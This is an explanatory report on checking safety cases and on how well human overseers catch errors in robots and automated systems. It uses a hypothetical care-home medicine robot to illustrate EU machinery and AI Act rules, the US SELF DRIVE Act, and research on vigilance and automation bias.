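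Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to manage risk and not presume safety. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. This would do more to correct the ignorance of those who wrote the Nimrod safety case than to make the checking independent. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each risk case, which would leave it badly placed to challenge the argument. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the review, now makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks.

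Even a checker with no stake in the result can check the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to examine how they were produced and neglect their substance. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen that auditors would "chase paper trails" without checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of the medicine robot could confirm that every test report is dated and signed without noticing that nobody had tested the robot on a wet floor.

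### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a leading critic of safety cases, holds that the problem starts before anyone checks them. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe. A team asked to make that argument is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Engineers trying to show that the robot stops for residents will think first of tests it should pass. If they were trying to make it hit someone, they might instead lay a dummy across a doorway in the dark.

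Wilkinson, who helped build the British and Australian offshore regimes, accepts the point about bias but says it is why these regimes depend on rigorous challenge by a strong regulator. He finds no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He also objects that her paper relies too heavily on Nimrod, which he considers a badly flawed example of the method. His defence is persuasive for an oil platform but less so for a care home, where a robot may start work before any regulator has read the safety case.

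Neither side can prove its view with accident figures, because major accidents are rare and companies that write safety cases change other things at the same time. Wilkinson cites a 2003 HSE review that found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards, but the review largely examined perceived benefits. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the method's value poor and the worry about confirmation bias credible. They work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence.

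One remedy is to make authors argue against their own safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, asks authors to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. They do this using counterclaims and whole "countercases", and record how they answered each defeater. In a countercase for the medicine robot, the authors would try to prove the top claim that the robot will injure a resident within a year.

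A safety case might claim that the robot stops short of anyone its scanner can see, and cite braking tests as evidence. A defeater, or reason to doubt this claim, might be that cleaners mop the corridor just before the morning round. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how Assurance 2.0 handles such doubts. The team making the case can defeat the doubt, here by repeating the tests on wet vinyl, or mitigate it, perhaps by halving the robot's speed until the floor is dry. They can also openly accept it as a residual doubt, which whoever approves the robot then accepts too. If the doubt is significant and they can neither remove nor reduce it, the safety case has failed.

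*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that engineers have used defeaters on real systems, but specialists disagree about how much confidence a resolved defeater should add. Resolving many doubts means little if another was never raised. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people writing a safety case may include weak, "confidence-inflating" defeaters because they are easy to dismiss. It proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that reason and the severity of the possible harm. On the Nimrod, such a record would have required someone to write down why H73 was tolerable. The reason might have been the fire suppression system that did not exist, and only someone who inspected the aircraft would have discovered that it was missing.

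The Military Aviation Authority's manual, drawing on the York researcher Tim Kelly, points out that building an argument and finding flaws in one are different skills, and that organisations often overlook the second. This supports having a separate assessor as well as self-criticism. If work on the safety case starts after engineers have finished the design and an assessor then finds a serious flaw, the company faces unwelcome choices, such as an expensive redesign or limits on the machine's use. Companies usually avoid these by writing what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", which concedes that something doesn't quite work and then explains why that is acceptable.

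### Do reviewers find the flaws?

All these remedies depend on a competent reader noticing a bad argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team independently read three real safety cases and mark every piece of faulty reasoning.

The first argument concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. One reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four of the 29 distinct fallacies appeared on both lists. Part of the difference arose because one faulty inference recurred throughout the argument, and one reviewer marked it every time while the other stopped after the first few. But each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and none of those passages were the same.

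In the second, on air traffic control across Europe, the reviewers marked 10 and 8 fallacies, again with four in common. Both noticed that the argument treated each region separately and did not cover what happens when an aircraft crosses from one to the next. In the third, on a store for radioactive waste, one reviewer marked three fallacies and the other none. They later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning.

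The study was designed to collect fallacies, not to measure reviewers, and it had only two readers. They judged the form of the arguments and were not experts in air traffic or geology. There was no complete list of flaws to check their findings against, so the results cannot show how many flaws both readers missed. The results do suggest that a second reader is worth having, and that one reader finding no flaws is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

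Greenwell and colleagues planned a better test, in which students and professional engineers would try to pick out the fallacious arguments from a set, with and without the group's list of fallacies. No results seem to have been published, and there appears to be no other trial in which researchers planted known flaws in safety cases and counted how many human reviewers found. HSE gives 1 in 10 as a conventional failure rate for an operator responding to an alarm, but nobody has a comparable figure for safety assessors.

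The nearest thing to such a test used a language model as the reviewer. *CoDefeater* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, now long outdated, two real safety cases for which human analysts had already listed defeaters. The model completely missed 17 of these, fewer than 15%. Those 17 tended to challenge an unstated assumption, the kind of doubt that would have mattered most for the Nimrod. Newer models may well do better, but comparing their answers with a human list cannot reveal flaws that the humans overlooked.

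### Conformity assessment in the EU

For most machines in Europe, the law allows manufacturers to check safety compliance themselves. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, specifies who must carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal safety requirements. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and, as corrected, applies from 20 January 2027. It does not require a document called a safety case. Instead, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The documentation must also cover the regulation's requirements for supervising autonomous mobile machines.

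Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For the six categories in Part A, the maker must always involve a notified body. Four of these are conventional, such as vehicle servicing lifts, and two concern machine learning. The first of those two is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The second is machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been placed on the market separately. For this machinery, the obligation covers only the learned system.

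Part B lists machines with more familiar dangers, such as certain saws and presses. It also lists protective devices that detect people. The maker may certify any of these alone if it applies harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. The maker of any machine outside both lists can certify it alone.

Small changes to the medicine robot would therefore change who checks it:

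| How the robot uses sensors or learning | Who certifies |
|---|---|
| A bought-in laser scanner with fixed rules triggers the brakes | The robot's maker alone; the scanner's maker alone if it follows the standards |
| A learned model reads room numbers and has no safety function | The robot's maker alone |
| A built-in learned detector triggers the brakes and keeps learning in use | A notified body for the detector, the maker for everything else |
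| The maker buys that detector as a separate safety component | A notified body for the component, the robot's maker for the robot |
| A learned detector triggers the brakes, but its developers froze it before sale | Unclear from the wording |

The last row matters because many detectors stop learning before they are shipped. "Self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers software that changes during use, but it is unclear whether it also covers a model that evolved only during training. If it doesn't, a maker could avoid the outside check by freezing the model, even though a frozen detector can miss a resident on the floor as easily as one that keeps learning.

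A notified body can work in several ways. In a type examination, it studies the technical documents and a specimen, and the maker then ensures that later machines match the specimen. In unit verification, it checks an individual machine. Under full quality assurance, it approves and monitors the maker's system for design, production and testing. This is closer to the process audits that Haddon-Cave and Cullen criticised.

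The maker chooses and pays the notified body, but the law gives the body's independence some protection. A national authority must approve the body, which must not design or sell the machines it assesses. Its assessors' pay must not depend on how many assessments they do or on their results. A maker that applies for a type examination must also declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient body. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documents for any machine and order an unsafe one off the market.

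For a robot whose learned detector triggers the brakes, the notified body would examine the detector but still leave out much of the safety argument, such as whether two care workers on the evening shift can push a broken-down robot out of a fire doorway.

### The SELF DRIVE Act in the United States

American car makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve a model before sale. A bill now before Congress would add a safety case to this arrangement for self-driving vehicles.

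Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026, and the House received the bill as H.R. 7390 on 5 February. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill would require manufacturers to develop a safety case showing that their vehicles do not present unreasonable risks, according to LegiPlex's summary, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would also create a national repository of data on crashes involving automated vehicles.

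Critics complain that manufacturers would not have to submit the safety case routinely. NHTSA could ask for it later, but the maker's own staff could be the only people who had read it when the cars reached the road. A duty to write the case would still make engineers state their assumptions and give investigators a dated document to compare with what happened. It would do little about confirmation bias, because Wilkinson's answer to Leveson depends on a regulator reading the case and challenging it.

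Routine submission would not be enough by itself either, because NHTSA would need engineers with the time and skill to find the weak points. A regulator that approved a thousand pages without reading them would repeat QinetiQ's mistake, and its approval would carry more authority. A middle course would be to require an independent assessor's report before deployment and let the agency call for the full file.

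The bill's supporters point to the harm that human drivers cause. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee that handled the bill, called autonomous vehicles "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", which he blamed for most crashes. It also reports that an industry group supports the bill and unions resist it. If Bilirakis is right about the technology, delaying it will mean more deaths. But a company's safety case has to establish that its own cars make fewer dangerous mistakes than people do, and the general promise of the technology is no reason to leave that case unread.

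The bill would also allow vehicles without steering wheels or other manual controls, so nobody inside could take over if the system made a mistake. And it would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, which could prevent a state from insisting on reading the safety case first.

On 10 February 2026 the subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The Lobby News' bill tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), records no later step and lists passage by the House and the Senate as pending.

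## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's errors in time?

Suppose the medicine robot's safety case includes the claim that staff can stop it at any time. To test that claim, a reviewer has to know how far the robot travels between the first sign of trouble and a complete stop.

### From the first sign to a standstill

The overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act, for example by pressing a stop button. The machine then takes time to receive the signal and brake. A practised overseer may combine some of the human steps, but a delay at any point adds to the total response time.

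The earlier estimate that the medicine robot travels nearly two metres before an alert person presses the button left out braking. The braking distance equals the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The table adds this distance for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second (a brisk walking pace) and at half that speed, with human response times of 1.5 and 2.7 seconds. It assumes that the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second.

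| Robot's speed | Human response | Travel during the response | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.3 m | 1.1 m | 3.4 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.7 s | 4.1 m | 1.1 m | 5.2 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 1.5 s | 1.1 m | 0.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 2.7 s | 2.0 m | 0.3 m | 2.3 m |

The table leaves out the delay between pressing the button and the brakes engaging. *ARTS* (2026), which describes a three-armed research robot for keyhole surgery, reports stopping distances of 0.72 millimetres at 10 millimetres per second and 7.76 millimetres at 100. Dividing distance by speed gives between 0.07 and 0.08 seconds at both speeds, so a fixed delay probably accounts for most of the distance. That is much shorter than the time a person takes to respond. A heavy robot on a wet vinyl floor would take much longer to stop.

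In cars that drive themselves until they request a takeover, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures come from a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, cited in Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused the data, explains that each case is itself the mean of one experimental condition, so the range doesn't show how long the slowest individuals took. Timing started with a takeover request or a triggering event on the road, and stopped when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. A care worker whose robot gives no warning has to notice the problem unaided, which could take far longer.

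Much of this research used driving simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average delay of only 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. Simulators may overstate the delay for people who sit at the controls and expect trouble. But neither figure applies to a care worker who has turned away to help someone into a chair. Liang and colleagues also warn against planning for the average, because a substantial minority of drivers need much more time. Earlier warnings help, but drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

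The danger can keep growing after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with assistance that controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road. In 65.6% of the analysed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the handover. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed, was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. This does not necessarily mean the drivers made things worse, because a braking car takes time to stop closing on the vehicle ahead. The data also include only takeovers that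 happened, so they cannot be used to measure how often a driver should have taken over and did not.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate, often with little thought about how to support that work.

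Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched an automated process for years may no longer be skilled at controlling it when it fails. A failing process also behaves unusually, so the operator then needs more skill than average. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time to prepare.

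Companies install a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, only judge whether the results look acceptable. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

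Greater reliability makes all of this harder. In the earlier calculation, the medicine robot missed one dangerous encounter a year. If ten care workers share the rounds equally, each will face such a miss about once in ten years, or once in twenty if engineers halve the robot's miss rate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

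Her paper draws on control-room practice and other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The title of a later journal assessment, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, suggests that its reputation has nonetheless lasted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) responds to her by calling human variability an indispensable asset. The two views are compatible. A care worker may notice that a resident is unsteady tonight, which no designer could have programmed into the robot, and still be looking elsewhere when the robot fails to detect the resident.

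### Attention, trust and alarms

Bainbridge held that people can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments, which began in the 1940s. In his best-known test, people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of such research. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second rests every five minutes markedly reduced it. A care home would therefore gain more from rotating the person who watches the robot than from telling staff to stay alert.

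Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, want more certainty before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that standard measures can't easily separate lapses in looking from the other two. The cause matters to designers because a sharper camera picture doesn't help a remote helper who isn't looking at it.

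The results transfer only roughly to robots. Some classic tests presented about 30 signals an hour, whereas a robot's overseer may go months without a serious failure and stop expecting one. But a robot heading towards a person is easier to see than a pointer's double step.

An overseer who is watching may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was right and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%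 accurate, respectively. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

A team led from the University of Nottingham studied how a real commercial AI tool affected readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without the tool and again six weeks later with it. Among the cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at those images. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract of the study, recommends setting the tool's thresholds with such misses in mind. The readers' errors depended on the tool's, so multiplying average human and machine miss rates is an unsafe way to estimate how often both miss a cancer.

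Despite this bias, the readers still rejected some of the tool's errors. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases in which the tool wrongly suggested cancer, compared with 21% when they worked alone. People may be better at dismissing a machine's false alarm than at finding what it missed. The study was small, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a useful product would be. Reading an X-ray also doesn't involve a moving machine, though the readers had around half a minute per case, more than a robot's overseer usually gets.

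Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire. Every participant followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned, even though a clearly marked safe route was available.

Alarms can help people notice errors, but only if people can pick out the important alarm. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. One group received every alarm, and another had the less critical ones filtered out. In two scenarios with few alarms, the groups' error rates did not differ significantly. In the third, a cooling fault set off many alarms, and the group with filtering was less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. The team compared many measures, so one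 significant difference in errors is modest evidence. The result is still relevant to the care home, where staff have to pick out a robot's alert from among residents' call bells.

### People supervising robots

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people who supervised a robot exploring a simulated environment. Novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when it worked inefficiently. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

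It makes sense to wait when a robot is stuck. But a robot that has failed to detect a person may keep driving at normal speed, without the visible sign the novices relied on.

Human intervention does not always improve on what the robot was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with remote-control experience supervised simulated robots in about 2,000 runs of three tasks. They tended to intervene as the robot stalled. By the study's reference measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

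Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested 20 people, mostly novices, with a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors. The participants also had to check the robot's object labels, so they could not watch it constantly. Each completed three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert, for example when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the remaining session, machine-learning software requested help when it predicted that the robot would not recover alone and that a person could help.

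| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Fewer, better-timed requests produced better results with less effort, although more than a third still led to no useful help. The robot took an average of 11 seconds to resume effective exploration after a learned request. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot would travel more than 16 metres in that time. This kind of help is suitable when a machine is stuck or waiting, but it comes too late to prevent an imminent collision with a person.

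*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) tested whether users could correct a service robot with a single button and found that they could, even for failures the robot could not detect itself. However, the participants were at an event, standing close by and watching. According to the paper, people who look away would catch fewer failures.

Evidence from software suggests that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which produced no visible error. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and a robot's collision would probably be more memorable than a software fault. Even so, a care provider shouldn't assume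 that one near miss will keep its staff watchful for months.

### Three kinds of human involvement

These overseers' powers ranged from pressing a button to choosing the robot's next destination. Chiodo and colleagues classify such arrangements using the theory of computation, in which a program can consult an outside source called an oracle. They treat the human as the oracle and count the "real queries", the points where the human's answer can change the range of possible results. The power to halt the process does not count as one.

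Three arrangements for human oversight tend to fail in different ways. Trivial monitoring involves no real queries. In an "endpoint action", the human makes a single choice at the end, which determines the result. In an "involved interaction", the human and the machine pass work back and forth, with no fixed limit on the number of queries.

| Arrangement | Example with the medicine robot | Likely failures |
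|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | A care worker walks beside it with a stop button | Fatigue, too much trust, or lack of courage or authority to press the button |
| Endpoint action | The remote helper picks one of three routes | A confusing or incomplete display, a late request, or one biased judgement with no second check |
| Involved interaction | The helper guides the robot from point to point | Unclear roles, accumulated errors, or many exchanges with little real influence |

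Chiodo and colleagues trace failures to five sources: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. Several can combine, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car first warned its driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human the most influence and reveals more of the machine's reasoning. In a physical setting, though, each query takes time, and a robot rolling towards a resident cannot wait for six answers as it could while standing in front of a trolley.

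Involving the helper more also makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose the robot injures someone after the helper has answered six of its questions. The record of questions and answers makes the decision easier to explain, but investigators may still be unable to tell whether the third answer, or the software's use of it, led to the injury. If the helper had made only one final choice, the record would show who chose the route but little about how the software arrived at the options.

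Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and legal responsibility unavoidable. Their argument is theoretical, and "unavoidable" may be too strong. Engineers could sometimes replay the journey in a simulator with one answer changed to see whether the robot would still have hit the resident, though the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. A clear record of the last human choice also doesn't make it fair to blame the person who made it, since they may have had no better option.

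### When people do prevent harm

None of the robot experiments counted injuries, so their evidence that oversight prevents physical harm is indirect. Jiang and colleagues made the clearest comparison, replaying 40 simulated situations with and without human help. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help. On real roads, Wang and Zhou found that when drivers braked, the average time to collision began to recover about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The drivers had reversed a dangerous approach, although nobody knows what the assistance would have done if they had left it on.

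Whether a person can help depends largely on how much time is available. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown for processes that can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

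Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, she recommended making it automatic. For a mobile robot, that means stopping by default when its sensors disagree or the helper does not answer, except in places where standing still is dangerous, such as fire doorways. She also held that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a control system can compensate for a fault and so hide it until the problem is beyond control. A medicine robot with a weakening brake should stop and report the fault instead of braking a little earlier each day.

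Practice can restore some of the skill that automation removes. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. Htin argues that training should cover how the system fails as well as how it normally works. Staff in the care home could rehearse by placing a dummy on the floor and setting the robot's scanner to ignore it. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also wanted operators to learn general strategies.

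How a machine asks for help also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. By analogy, "Is anyone in the doorway of room 12?" is a better question for the remote helper than "Proceed?", because it directs attention to a particular hazard and lets the helper reply that the camera does not show the doorway. A specific question can still get a wrong answer, as happened when a remote helper misjudged a school bus in Austin. Htin suggests having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which should reduce automation bias but takes extra time.

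People can also do some of the oversight before the machine moves. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue for combining live monitoring with rules, limits and conditions for calling a human, which people set in advance and revise after inspecting what happened. Their argument is philosophical and concerns AI agents in general, but it suits a robot whose dangerous moments last a second or two. The care home's manager could study the floor plan and limit the robot to 0.5 metres per second past bedroom doors. With the braking assumed earlier, a care worker who responds in 1.5 seconds would then stop it within 0.9 metres.

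## What does the law require of human overseers and those who appoint them?

European Union law places almost all oversight duties on the organisations that make and use automated systems, rather than on the person who watches them. The main statute is the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. EU documents call these stand-alone systems. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

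### Duties of manufacturers and deployers

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026). Manufacturers can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The design must also help the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it. The overseer needs a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system "in a safe state".

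Switching off a hospital pump that adjusts a patient's drug dose by itself could kill the patient if the drug keeps up their blood pressure. A safe state might instead be to continue at the last dose a nurse approved.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the deployer, here the hospital, must do when using the pump. It must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority presumably means the nurse may override the pump without first consulting a manager. The hospital must also monitor the pump, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives before it brings in such a system. If the hospital has reason to think the pump may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the pump and alert the manufacturer or distributor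 and the authorities.

Articles 14 and 26 place no duty on the nurse personally, so she does not breach them if she ignores an alarm. She may still break her employer's rules or her profession's standards, and the articles don't protect her from blame.

### How well must the oversight work?

The Act does not define effective oversight. Article 14 sets no maximum response time or miss rate and no limit on how many machines one person may watch. It requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Its only number applies to remote biometric identification, where in most cases at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The manufacturer of a machine that can injure someone is the first to judge how much oversight is enough.

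A hospital could therefore have complete paperwork but poor oversight. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the hospital might assign a nurse with eleven other patients to monitor the pump constantly. It is arguable whether she has the "necessary support", which could include relief from other work, although the article doesn't specify this.

The wording on automation bias requires little, since helping a nurse stay aware of a bias is easier than reducing it. In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an interviewee complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person looks over it.

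It is also unclear how much oversight can take place in advance. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues say that such regulation assumes identifiable moments when a person can step in, which an agent carrying out a long stream of small actions may not have. They recommend setting rules in advance, which they consider arguably in line with Article 14. The article partly supports this, since it allows measures that the manufacturer builds in. But it also calls for a means of interrupting the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a manufacturer that builds in a speed limit would probably still have to fit a stop button if one could prevent injuries.

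Technical standards may eventually specify these requirements more precisely. The Commission must also publish guidelines on how to apply both articles. Such guidelines influence regulators but don't bind courts. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidance on compliance will follow the draft on classification published in May.

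### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the Act before its high-risk rules took effect. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Parliament adopted its position by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

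The law postpones the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay to late technical standards, which left companies unsure how to show that they complied.

Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The duties begin only when the manufacturer significantly changes the design. A clinic that buys a pump in 2030 could therefore have no duties under Article 26 if the model first went on sale in 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, manufacturers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any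 case.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. However, it now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. Software that the manufacturer intends solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not meet this first condition.

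The second test limits how much the change can achieve. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predate the amendment but interpret "safety function" in much the same way. They compare two kinds of heating software. One learns a household's habits and schedules the heating to save energy. It is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. The other also saves energy, by making a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules just by describing its software as an efficiency feature.

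### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

Most robots count as machinery in EU law, and the Omnibus went further for machinery. In it, the European Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, which lists product laws. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Articles 14 and 26, apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft.

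The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a power in an existing law. The acts must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

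The Commission does not appear to have published such an act by early December 2026. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the text by about the start of June 2028 to meet the deadline, which would leave manufacturers almost no time to redesign anything. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

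In the meantime, robots will be subject to the oversight rules in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and is more concrete than Article 14. It has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can perform its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. The medicine robot fits this description. The person responsible for supervising such a machine is the "supervisor", and a "supervisory function" lets that person monitor it remotely, though not permanently, receive alerts and give limited orders.

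Where such a function is relevant, the supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function must allow these commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and when its protective devices are working. It must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and alert them when a present or impending danger requires them to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is inactive.

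These rules would change the medicine robot's remote support. The helper who released it at the linen trolley could not see the bedroom doorway the resident stepped out of. If that doorway is part of the robot's working area, the function should have blocked the order. Letting the helper choose between three routes, or guide the robot from point to point, seems to go beyond the permitted orders. The manufacturer might have to treat this as remote control, which has separate rules in the regulation.

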